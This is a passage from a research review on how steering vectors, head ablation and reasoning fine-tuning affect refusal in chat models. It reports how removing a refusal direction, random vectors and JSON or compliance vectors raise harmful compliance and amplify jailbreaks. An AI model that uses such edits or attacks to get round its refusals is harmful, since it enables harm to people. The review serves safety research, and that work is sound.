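These results depend on which settings the researchers kept and which skills they tested. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) addressed both problems by setting a limit on lost competence in advance and then checking the chosen settings on new questions. Raj steered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights both up and down on seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy, acceptance of correction and a survival instinct, for a total of 56 cases.

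In each case, Raj picks the strength α that changes the behaviour most among those that satisfy

min over k of L_k(α) ≥ −ε

where k runs over three tests (MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense), L_k is the lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy, and ε is the budget. A strength of zero is always allowed. A setting passes the final check if the behaviour still shifts and all three tests stay within budget on new questions.

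| Budget | Cases with a usable strength above zero | Of these, passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The failures at the 1-point margin are partly statistical. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower bound on the change in accuracy is about 1 point below zero, so the setting barely passes or fails. This matters much less at the 3-point margin, where most settings pass. Random vectors of the same length hardly changed the behaviours, so general disruption doesn't explain the effect of steering on them.

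Steering that stays within the budget can still harm skills the budget doesn't measure. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10 points on average. Raj used only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average is large enough to worry a developer who cares about reasoning. The steering also worked less well when the models wrote free answers instead of answering multiple-choice questions. Sycophancy still rose and fell with the steering, but refusal fell when steered down and didn't rise when steered up, and hallucination rose slightly either way.

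A developer can often change a value-like behaviour while keeping scores on three chosen skills within a few points of where they were. This doesn't show that the model keeps all its other skills, and mathematics seems to be one of the easier ones to lose.

### Weakening reasoning and keeping refusal

There is less evidence for the other half of the double dissociation. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) switched off the attention heads that seemed most useful for reasoning and checked whether the models still behaved safely. They set the heads' weights to zero, which is not strictly an inference-time intervention but has the same effect as removing those heads' contributions to the hidden states.

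They first trained a separate probe on every attention head for each of two tasks. The reasoning probes classified whether the answer following a commonsense question was correct or wrong, and the safety probes classified whether a prompt was harmful or an ordinary question typed into a search engine. The safety probes were almost 100% accurate from the first layers on. The reasoning probes stayed near the 50% expected from guessing through the first 11 layers, and later rose to a little over 60%.

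Hu and colleagues then switched off the 10% of heads in those first 11 layers that had the most accurate reasoning probes. When they retrained the probes, the reasoning probes were near 50% accuracy everywhere, while the safety probes were still close to 100%.

This is weak evidence of a clean separation, because the reasoning probes had little more than ten points of accuracy to lose. The heads may also have been selected partly by chance. Each probe's test set held about 300 examples, so a head with no information about reasoning would score 53.7% or better one time in ten. The first 11 layers of Llama 2 7B have 352 heads, so about 35 would reach that score by luck, as many as the researchers switched off. They describe no comparison with randomly chosen heads, so switching off any 35 early heads may do the same damage. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*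 (2026) gives two more reasons for caution, both from earlier work: heads that predict harm well need not be the ones that safety depends on, and other heads can partly make up for missing ones.

The safety probes, by contrast, probably had too easy a task. Requests for help with crimes differ from search queries in topic, vocabulary and phrasing, and a probe can use any of these to tell them apart. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe trained to recognize malicious prompts scored 99.0% on AdvBench, one of the datasets that Hu and colleagues used, but 24.4% on a cleaned version that controls for such patterns. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) picked up more than the words of a prompt, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A damaged model could lose much of its ability to judge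 harm and still keep enough information about topic for a probe like this to score well.

The behavioural results, which the paper puts in an appendix, are better evidence.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy, before and after | Responses judged safe, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.4% → 23.8% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.7% → 33.4% | 99.6% → 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3% → 32.8% | 97.0% → 98.2% |

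Reasoning got much worse. Llama 2 7B scored close to 20% on the commonsense questions, which is what guessing would score if the models were choosing among the usual five options. Safety scores from the classifier Llama Guard 3 hardly changed. But a model that rambles without refusing, or that refuses everything, would also score close to 100%, and the appendix has no test of harmless requests that could tell these cases apart. The harmful requests were also plainly worded, so a weakened tendency to respond safely might still be enough for them but fail when someone rewords the request.

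Hu and colleagues conclude from their result that the models refuse by recognizing surface patterns, without working out why a request is harmful. If so, the experiment separates reasoning only from a refusal habit, and leaves open whether deeper values would survive the loss of reasoning. The researchers then trained models to explain their refusals step by step. For Llama 2 7B, this lowered the average attack success rate to 7.6%, compared with 26.0% after safety training without explanations. If refusal in the new models depends on reasoning, switching off reasoning heads should weaken it. The separation would then come from how developers trained the original models, and better safety training might undo it.

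### What the two halves prove together

Both sets of experiments include Llama 2 7B and 13B. In the 7B model, removing the refusal direction raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 0% to 22.6% with the default system prompt, and to 79.9% without that prompt. Its scores on the competence tests stayed within the original model's 99% confidence intervals. Switching off the early heads lowered the same model's reasoning accuracy by 18 points but barely reduced its safety.

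Refusal of plain requests and accuracy on standard tests must depend on partly different parts of the model, so it is possible to change them separately. The second result alone doesn't show this, because refusing a blatantly harmful request may just be easier than answering a commonsense question, and easy tasks survive more damage. But if refusal and reasoning used the same parts of the model and differed only in difficulty, any edit that disabled refusal should have hurt reasoning first, and in the first result, removing the refusal direction didn't.

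The argument doesn't extend to an arbitrary reasoning vector. Arditi and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Raj all searched for edits that left competence unchanged, and at the strictest budget Raj's procedure selected no edit in 32 of 56 cases. Developers usually select a reasoning vector for accuracy alone, so nothing in the process favours one that leaves refusal unchanged. When Ong and colleagues steered one behaviour and measured others, they found significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested. It is therefore a poor default to assume that a reasoning vector has no side effects, whether or not a developer can remove the harm to safety afterwards.

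Hu and colleagues showed that refusal can survive an edit that makes a model reason worse, but an edit that improves reasoning could affect refusal differently. A model that reasons better may find more arguments for complying, or notice harms it used to miss.

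## The view that competence and values share machinery

On this view, a double dissociation shows only that a careful search can find ways to change values and competence separately. Everything a model does passes through one residual stream, and safety training teaches the model to refuse when its hidden states fall in certain regions. A developer who moves the hidden states for another purpose may push them out of those regions without noticing, even when using only harmless data. The evidence comes from reasoning training, which changes the weights, and from steering vectors learned from harmless requests.

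### Vectors learned from harmless requests

*Steering Externalities* tested two behaviors that a company might well want from a chatbot: refusing fewer innocent requests, and answering in JSON, a data format that other programs can process. It tested them in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B.

For the compliance vector, the researchers paired 100 everyday instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer, and extracted the main direction separating the two. For the JSON vector, they compared hidden states for 400 requests with and without an added instruction to answer in JSON. They then moved each hidden state along the resulting unit vector u until its component reached z̄, the average for prompts that ask for JSON:

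h′ = h + (z̄ − h·u)u

A hidden state that already has this component does not change. The researchers measured each vector's benefit on 100 new prompts and its unwanted effects on all 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, which they did not reword.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless requests, unsteered → compliance vector | 9% → 6% | 2% → 0% | 18% → 1% |
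| Valid JSON, unsteered → JSON vector | 61% → 74% | 63% → 69% | 69% → 81% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, unsteered | 0% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, JSON vector | 11.5% | 20.0% | 15.5% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, compliance vector | 16.0% | 38.5% | 25.5% |

For Llama 3, the compliance vector did much more harm than good. It prevented two refusals in 100 harmless requests but led the model to fulfil 146 more of the 400 harmful ones.

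The compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, even though it was derived from harmless instructions. If a model has one general tendency to refuse, weakening it for harmless requests will also weaken it for harmful ones, which would explain the compliance result. The JSON vector is better evidence for shared machinery, because a data format has nothing to do with harm. Some of its effect may still come from disturbing the hidden states in any direction, since *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that even random vectors can raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

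The researchers also ran an automated attack called CoP against each model. It succeeded on 71% to 77% of the requests without steering, 79.5% to 90.2% with the JSON vector, and 81.2% to 94.2% with the compliance vector. Only one of the six increases was clearly larger with the attack than without it, although the researchers call steering a force multiplier for attacks. The JSON vector raised Gemma's rate by 12 points without the attack and 19 with it. The other increases for Gemma and Llama 2 were about the same either way. Both of Llama 3's increases were smaller with the attack, and the compliance vector's fell from 36.5 points to 10, perhaps because an attack that already succeeds 71% of the time leaves less room for an increase. The researchers tried two other attacks on Llama 2 with 50 requests. Both did better against the steered model, though the JSON vector added only two or three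 successes to each.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found clearer amplification across a wider range of behaviours. Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points on plain requests, but often raised it by more than 30 points when combined with simple attacks. Within the Qwen family, the larger models changed more, despite starting from lower rates. If that pattern holds in other model families, experiments on small models may understate the problem.

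### Why a data format would affect refusal

*Steering Externalities* proposes that the vectors do most of their damage in the first few tokens of the reply. Earlier research had suggested that safety training is shallow in this sense: it mainly teaches a model to open with a refusal, and once the model has opened some other way, it tends to carry on and answer. The probability of a whole reply splits into two factors:

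P(reply) = P(first k tokens) × P(remaining tokens, given the first k)

Suppose a model opens 98 of 100 replies to harmful requests with a refusal and always continues as it began. An edit that lowers the 98 to 80 raises harmful replies from 2% to 20%, the same increase that the JSON vector caused in Llama 3. The edit can do this without changing the model's tendency to continue as it began.

To test this, the researchers took 125 harmful answers written by another model and compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models at each position. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens, especially on harmful requests, and the difference soon levelled off. That fits the explanation, but a JSON vector that works would have to change the first token anyway, because a reply in JSON usually starts with a bracket.

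The two behaviours may therefore share little more than the opening of the reply. A model could write a refusal inside the JSON, but its safety training probably contained few examples of that. The same problem could arise with reasoning vectors. Part of the gain from the trained mathematics vectors came from making the answer open with "To" or "Step". A model that starts its reply to a harmful request that way has skipped the apology that would begin a refusal.

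*Steering Externalities* also offers an explanation in terms of hidden states. Let w be a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and suppose that the model refuses whenever the score w·h is above some threshold. Adding αv to the hidden state changes the score by

α(w·v)

so a vector that points even slightly away from w lowers the score of every request, and those just above the threshold drop below it. The researchers projected the hidden states from a late layer onto a two-dimensional map and drew a line between harmful and harmless requests. With the compliance vector, 60.8% of the harmful requests landed on the harmless side, and with the JSON vector 58.2% did.

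The map is weak evidence. Its projection method, t-SNE, keeps similar points together but distorts larger distances, so a line on the map need not correspond to any boundary the model uses. The crossings also don't closely match the models' behaviour. No model fulfilled more than 20% of the harmful requests with the JSON vector, so many requests that crossed the line must still not have produced a harmful answer.

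### Vectors for other purposes, including reasoning

Other teams have found similar side effects. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B towards corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or shutdown. The attack success rate on 320 plainly worded harmful requests rose from 28.7% to 45.0%. They calculate this rate as one minus the refusal rate, so it may include some replies that neither refuse nor help. The vector may have made the model more willing to go along with people in general, which is a problem for attempts to make models safer by making them easier to correct.

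Aravindan and colleagues also removed the part of the vector along a refusal direction. This didn't fully restore Qwen's safety, so overlap with that one direction can't be the only cause of the safety loss. The rest of the vector may have affected refusal through later layers.

Standard tests can miss this kind of damage if they include only plainly harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, studied steering meant to stop models from refusing innocent requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The steered models kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, but became more likely to comply with disguised ones.

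None of these vectors was meant to improve reasoning, but a later version of *Steering Externalities*, for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, adds vectors for truthfulness and reasoning performance. According to its abstract, these also erode safety, which is the most direct evidence so far that a reasoning edit can weaken refusal. But a developer can't tell from the abstract whether the reasoning vector weakens safety slightly or severely. The abstract gives one figure for all the vectors together, attack success rates of over 80%, and the February version gave the same figure before the reasoning vector was added. It also doesn't report how much the reasoning vector improved reasoning.

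### Training on reasoning problems

Most of the detailed evidence on reasoning and refusal comes from experiments that change a model's weights. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) coined the term "reasoning-induced misalignment" for cases where a model becomes more willing to help with harmful requests as its reasoning gets stronger. They use GPT-4.1 to score replies to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and count scores of 3 or more as misaligned.

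One of their experiments switches on the written thinking of four Qwen3 models without changing the weights. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the misalignment rate rose from 7.6% to 23.1% while accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 11.7% to 42.9%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, misalignment rose from 7.4% to 14.1% while mathematics accuracy barely changed (41.7% to 42.1%). Extra thinking can therefore weaken refusal without making the model much better at hard problems.

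Yan and colleagues then trained eight models on harmless mathematics problems. The table gives the change in misalignment rate, in percentage points. MATH401 consists of direct calculations with no written steps, and GSM8K has word problems with worked solutions. The last two columns use longer GSM8K solutions. GPT-4o-mini edited one set to remove what the researchers call effort-minimizing patterns, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess or settling for part of the task, and the other to include them.

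| Model | MATH401 | GSM8K | Long solutions, patterns removed | Long solutions, patterns included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.2 | +8.7 | −5.7 | +22.2 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | +1.5 | +5.8 | −6.8 | +21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | −2.6 | +11.3 | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | −4.7 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.4 | −0.1 | −2.1 | +21.1 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | 0.0 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +5.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +4.0 | +14.2 | +29.2 | +36.0 |
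| OLMoE-7x1B | −2.4 | −0.4 | −0.7 | +4.6 |

On average, GSM8K raised misalignment by about 5 points. When the models only copied text from the same problems, average misalignment changed by just −0.05 points, so the wording of the math problems did not cause the increase.

The models varied widely around this average, though. Four of the eight changed by less than a point after training on GSM8K. Training on direct calculation reduced Qwen3-4B's safety more than training on worked solutions did, which is hard to explain if learning to reason causes the harm. In five models, misalignment fell after training on long solutions without the shortcuts. If reasoning ability and refusal competed for the same parts of the model, careful reasoning should do at least as much damage as careless reasoning. These results suggest that the harm depends instead on the style of reasoning a model learns, although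 Mixtral is a conspicuous exception.

The evidence for shared machinery in the strict sense comes from individual neurons. Yan and colleagues identified neurons that safety depends on and found that mathematics training changed them more than it changed control neurons. Their measure of entanglement is high when safety falls and mathematics improves within the same group of neurons. It was higher for the safety-critical neurons, and it correlated with the model's overall loss of safety. Some of that correlation is expected because the measure includes a fall in safety, so the comparison with control neurons is more informative. According to a later paper's summary, switching off the entangled neurons both increased misalignment and weakened reasoning. Hu and colleagues found the opposite when they switched off attention heads in the early layers, but both results may be right because the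 two teams disabled different components.

### A reasoning direction and a safety direction

In the later paper, *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) look for the connection in the geometry of hidden states, which brings their work closer to steering. They trained two small chat models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, on 10,000 harmless problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning, with long written solutions. They then tested the models on 300 harmful requests, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and three reasoning tests.

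| Test | 3B, before → after | 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 10.0% → 20.3% | 13.3% → 25.3% |
| SafetyBench (safety knowledge) | 69.1% → 57.9% | 79.5% → 76.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.7% → 28.6% | 33.3% → 35.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 4.2% → 5.8% | 10.4% → 10.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.4% → 4.2% | 10.4% → 7.5% |

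Harmful compliance roughly doubled in both models, but reasoning hardly improved. Two of the six reasoning scores fell, and most of the changes on AIME are small compared with the variation between runs. The study's criterion for reasoning-induced misalignment requires only that safety gets worse while reasoning holds steady or improves, so it is unclear whether better reasoning led to the increase in harmful compliance.

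Zhu and colleagues describe seven combinations of model, data and training settings, and only these two met the criterion. The others were the 3B model trained on a different mathematics dataset, Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B, and two runs of Qwen2.5 14B. Failing the criterion doesn't always mean that the model stayed safe. Gemma's safety results were mixed and its mathematics got worse, while Ministral's reasoning deteriorated substantially without any rise in harmful compliance. A developer can't tell from these results whether reasoning training will weaken refusal in a new model.

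The researchers computed two directions at each layer of the original models to find out what had happened in the two affected models. The safety direction is the average difference between hidden states for refusals and for compliant answers to 520 harmful requests. The reasoning direction is the average difference between hidden states for correct solutions and for the model's own incorrect ones, over four sets of problems. The correct solutions come from answer keys, so this direction, like the mathematics vector described earlier, also reflects who wrote the solutions.

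They then measured the cosine between the two directions after whitening, which rescales the space so that hidden states vary equally in every direction. Without whitening, two unrelated directions can look similar just because hidden states vary much more along some axes than others. The whitened cosine was negative from layer 10 onwards in the 3B model and layer 4 onwards in the 7B model, with an average size of about 0.13. In those layers, moving towards correct reasoning therefore also moves the hidden state slightly away from refusal.

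A cosine of 0.13 is small but probably not noise, since two random directions in spaces this large typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The long run of negative layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because each layer's hidden state is mostly the previous one plus a small change, so neighbouring layers tend to agree.

After the two models were trained, probes that classified whether a request was harmful were still 98% accurate in both. Probes that predicted whether the model would refuse or comply became, at every layer, no more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognize harm but no longer act on it.

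The harm probe may have detected only topic or wording, and the second half of the conclusion also needs qualifying. About three quarters of the replies or more still didn't fulfil the harmful request, so the models hadn't started refusing at random, but the probe could no longer predict which requests would succeed. A model trained to think at length may decide whether to comply while it writes, in which case hidden states from before the answer wouldn't contain the decision yet. The harmful replies were indeed concentrated among those with extended thinking.

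The hidden states also changed inconsistently across the two models. In the layers where safety-related changes were largest, training moved the 7B model's hidden states away from refusal by an average of 7.08 along the safety direction. In the 3B model, these layers moved in different directions and the average was almost zero (−0.013), yet harmful compliance rose by nearly as much as in the 7B model. Across individual requests, the study reports correlations of 0.475 for the 3B model and 0.277 for the 7B model between this movement and the rise in harmfulness. Under the paper's sign convention, a positive correlation would mean that harmfulness rose more on requests where the hidden states moved towards refusal, unless the comparison subtracts the trained model's score from the original's or uses only the size of the movement. The correlations therefore show that the movement and the rise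 in harmfulness are related, but they are shaky evidence for the direction of the relationship.

Zhu and colleagues tested their account by penalizing any movement along the safety direction during training. Harmful compliance returned to 10.0% in the 3B model and 11.3% in the 7B model, and most reasoning scores changed little. If that result holds up, the loss of safety was avoidable, and safety and reasoning don't overlap so much that one has to get worse. But the penalty made the 7B model use extended thinking less often, so part of the recovery may have come from suppressing the reasoning habit that training was supposed to instil.

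### What a cosine of −0.13 can do

Suppose a developer pushes a hidden state a distance of 10 along the reasoning direction. With a cosine of −0.13, its coordinate along the safety direction changes by

10 × (−0.13) = −1.3

Less than 2% of the push's squared length lies along the safety direction, since the square of 0.13 is about 0.017. Whether a shift of −1.3 matters depends on how close the model was to changing its answer.

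Assume that the model refuses when the safety coordinate is above a threshold. Assume also that the coordinates of harmful requests follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a natural scale in whitened space. The same push then has very different effects, depending on how far above the threshold the average harmful request lies:

| Average distance above the threshold | Not refused before the push | Not refused after the push |
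|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 24.2% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 90.3% |

In the first case, a developer with a few hundred test requests would probably see no change. In the second, the model complies with harmful requests ten times as often. The third might describe requests that an attacker has already disguised well enough that the model complies half the time. A vector can therefore do the same thing in both settings yet look safe on plain requests and fail badly under attack, which is the pattern Goyal and Daumé found.

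However, a distance of 10 is a strong push on this scale. A push of 2 would change the safety coordinate by only −0.26, and the middle row would go from 2.3% to 4.1%. But many interventions add a vector at every layer, and these pushes can build up in the residual stream. The function vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were also dozens of times longer than the natural differences between hidden states.

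The cosine between the safety and reasoning directions may explain little of the shift in the 7B model. If this overlap were the only cause, training would have had to move hidden states about 54 along the reasoning direction to move them −7.08 along the safety direction, yet the model's reasoning scores barely changed. This estimate is rough because the cosine was computed in whitened space and the movement was not. Still, it suggests that something else in the training, perhaps the model's new tendency to write long solutions, moved the hidden states along the safety direction directly.

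### From weights back to hidden states

A vector that improves reasoning may not weaken refusal, even where reasoning training does. Training changes how the model responds to its hidden states and can overwrite what safety training put there. An added vector leaves those responses intact, and the developer can remove it or reduce its strength. The trained models also learned from thousands of long solutions written by another model, so they may have picked up that model's habits and way of handling requests along with its mathematics. A short vector can hold much less of this information.

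In other respects, a steering vector could be worse than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change how a model handles mathematics problems while leaving its responses to other prompts mostly unchanged, whereas a fixed vector usually shifts the hidden states at every token of every request, including harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao et al., 2026) also reports that steering can cause emergent misalignment. Researchers first found this failure in fine-tuning, where a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated tasks. That evidence concerns vectors for bad behaviour, so it is a poor guide to what a mathematics vector would do.

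Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors that matched full training on grade-school mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. Testing both versions of the model on the same harmful requests would show whether refusal weakens equally in both when the gain in competence is the same. If only the fully trained model complied more often, the damage would come from changing the weights, and the studies of reasoning training would provide little evidence about steering.

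## The view that only the threshold for refusing moves

Testing steered and trained models on the same harmful requests would show how much refusal each had lost, but not what the loss means. On a deflationary view, it may mean very little. Safety training adds refusal as a thin decision step on top of what a model already knows and prefers, and almost any disturbance can upset that step. The model still represents the harm in a request and still counts it as a reason against helping, but needs a stronger signal before it refuses. As a simplified rule, the model refuses if

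weight on harm × perceived harm > threshold

In these terms, the three explanations given earlier for a lost refusal are less perceived harm, a lower weight on harm, and a higher threshold for refusing.

### Random directions and refusal

Random vectors provide surprising evidence that the decision to refuse is fragile. A random vector can't carry a new goal, a data format or another model's style, so if adding one to the hidden states removes a refusal, that refusal was probably easy to disturb.

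*The Rogue Scalpel* tested this on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, all of which the unsteered models refused. For Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B, the researchers drew 1,000 random directions and added them to the hidden states at a middle layer. They set the strength to 0.75 of the average length of a hidden state at that layer for Llama, and 0.5 for the other two. At that strength, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1%, so the vectors hadn't broken the model in general. The judge model counted garbled text as safe, so garbled text doesn't explain the results either.

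Llama complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen 3.8%, averaged over all vectors and prompts. The headline range of 1% to 13% reflects differences between models and prompts. Llama complied with 13% of requests involving fraud or deception, but only 0.1% of those involving sexual content or economic harm. If there is a threshold, some refusals are evidently much closer to it than others.

The researchers also took 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits hidden states into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable concept. Llama again complied 4.6% of the time, and some of the most damaging features stood for harmless concepts such as brand identity. Of the 1,000 features, 817 led to at least one harmful answer, but this adds little to the 4.6% figure. If every attempt succeeded independently at that rate, 99% of the features would succeed at least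 once in 100 prompts. The harmful answers were more concentrated in particular features than this calculation assumes, and the most damaging feature worked on 35 prompts.

These harmful features barely overlapped with a known refusal direction. *The Rogue Scalpel* suggests that steering instead disrupts the early and middle layers where a refusal takes shape. Simple dilution may also contribute. These models rescale each hidden state to a standard size before every attention and MLP step. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the original hidden state, so adding one at 0.75 times its length gives a total length of

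√(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25

Rescaling shrinks everything that was in the hidden state to 80% of its former size, including any signal of harm or refusal. The model may still answer most knowledge questions correctly but stop refusing requests that were just above the refusal threshold. This dilution can't be the whole cause, because different vectors of the same length make the model comply with different prompts that it would otherwise refuse.

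### Why average scores hardly move

In other studies, random directions seem to have almost no effect. Ong and colleagues found that random directions moved behaviour scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, and Raj measured an average shift of 0.001, compared with 0.124 for learned vectors. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates hidden states within a plane, reports that rotating them in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models.

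Much of the disagreement comes from averaging. Ong and colleagues use 96 prompts, of which only 16 are borderline requests. Suppose a random vector turned 4.6% of those 16 from a clear refusal, scored 4, into full compliance, scored 1. The average refusal score would change by

0.046 × 3 × 16/96 = 0.023

Their design cannot detect effects smaller than about 0.10, so the average would hide a failure rate that would worry most developers. The real change would probably be even smaller, since some of the borderline requests are harmless and a model should answer them anyway.

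The strength of the intervention also matters. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers the kinds of events in a model's stories, a random direction changed the rate of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one high strength and by 7.8 at twice that strength. Ablating a random direction changes a hidden state very little, because the state usually has only a small component along that direction. Such a control is therefore weak evidence of what adding a long random vector would do.

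The result also depends on which failure the researchers count. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) amplified random features in Gemma 2 9B and got no refusals of harmless questions in 150 attempts. Random disturbance may stop a refusal much more easily than it starts one, which makes sense if refusing requires a specific signal that many kinds of disturbance can interrupt.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

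The deflationary view also requires that the model still recognize harm, which the fragility of refusal doesn't show. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Hidden states at the last token of the user's request group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, group by whether the model will refuse.

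Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

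The result for the refusal direction is hard to interpret because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a typical word of refusal. A vector that merely favours such words would produce it whatever the model represented about harm. The result for the harmfulness direction has replicated only in part. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that this direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B it flipped none in a test that matched the vectors' lengths and included a random control.

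Reblitz-Richardson also removed the refusal direction and checked moral judgement. In OLMo-3 7B, refusals fell from 25% to zero while moral judgement hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on moral judgements fell from 75% to 60.4%, whereas ablating random directions left it at 74.7%. *The Rogue Scalpel* perturbed Llama 3.1 8B with random vectors, so the model's loss of refusals may be less superficial than it looks.

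Another of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments suggests why the two models differ. It copies part of the hidden state between matched requests that call for opposite moral judgements, using a growing set of directions related to morality. In OLMo, going from 1 to 16 directions raised the effect on moral judgement from 5% to 66% of a full copy's effect, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Refusal in OLMo seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm. In Llama, a restricted copy affected refusal (85%) about as much as judgement (79%), so an edit to refusal is more likely to change moral judgement too. The OLMo comparison used only 42 pairs, and a confidence interval for the gap between the two effects includes zero.

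The choice of layer also matters. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions of Llama 3.1 8B are nearly perpendicular in late layers but closely aligned around layer 12. Developers who steer in the middle layers, as many do, may therefore shift the model along both directions. The paper also reports that models' hidden states represent harm while the models write a harmful answer, even when those states did not represent it in the prompt. However, the direction used to detect harm in answers came from comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may partly detect the topic.

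Jailbreaks can weaken a model's recognition of harm as well as its refusal. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that effective adversarial rewordings lower the perceived harmfulness of a request in most of the models they tested. The threshold view may also oversimplify refusal, since *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five steering directions together fail to capture it in general contexts.

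### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also decline questions they can't answer, which is part of being honest. If both kinds of refusal use the same decision step, an edit that weakens it could make a model make up answers more often without changing how much it values honesty.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four matched questions. A set might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, which no model can know, and the phone number of a real private person, which a model shouldn't give out. Each of these questions has a matched control that the model should answer. The researchers computed one direction for knowledge-based refusals and another for safety-based refusals by subtracting the controls' hidden states from those of the matching questions. At the layer where the two directions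 were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models.

Probes trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge questions, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety questions, not far above guessing. The reasons for refusing become clearly distinguishable only in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the decision to refuse forms before the specific reason for it, so an edit along a general refusal direction may affect both kinds of refusal. However, their steering tests added the directions but didn't remove them.

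Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered Qwen3 1.7B both away from refusal and towards it. Without steering, the model answered 235 of 784 factual questions correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. Steering away from refusal turned most of the refusals into confident wrong answers but left the correct answers intact. Steering towards refusal made most of the wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third continued as refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the hidden states led to the same share continuing as refusals.

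In this small model, the direction mainly controls how an answer begins. The model's refusals may not have reflected much self-knowledge, since all 147 came on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions name a year. False answers can therefore rise after an edit because the model has lost a habit of refusing, though they mislead the user whatever the cause.

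### The refusal cliff

In a reasoning model, the refusal signal can also disappear after the model has considered the request. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers and applied it to every token of the chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, such as those distilled from DeepSeek R1, the probe's refusal score rose to about the level of well-aligned models and stayed there, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the thinking. Phi-4 and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop.

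The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers. Switching off about 3% of heads cut the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from a little over 30% to below 10% for two of the distilled models. Safety training on just 700 examples chosen for their steep drops also cut it, to 5% and 3%. Such a quick recovery suggests the models already had most of what they needed to refuse.

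A high score doesn't prove that the models intended to refuse, since this probe, like the safety probes discussed earlier, may have detected only a harmful topic. Either way, the models had information that could have led to a refusal and didn't use it. An inference-time intervention on every token also changes those last few tokens, and could prevent a refusal there without visibly changing the earlier reasoning.

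### Refusing in words and acting with tools

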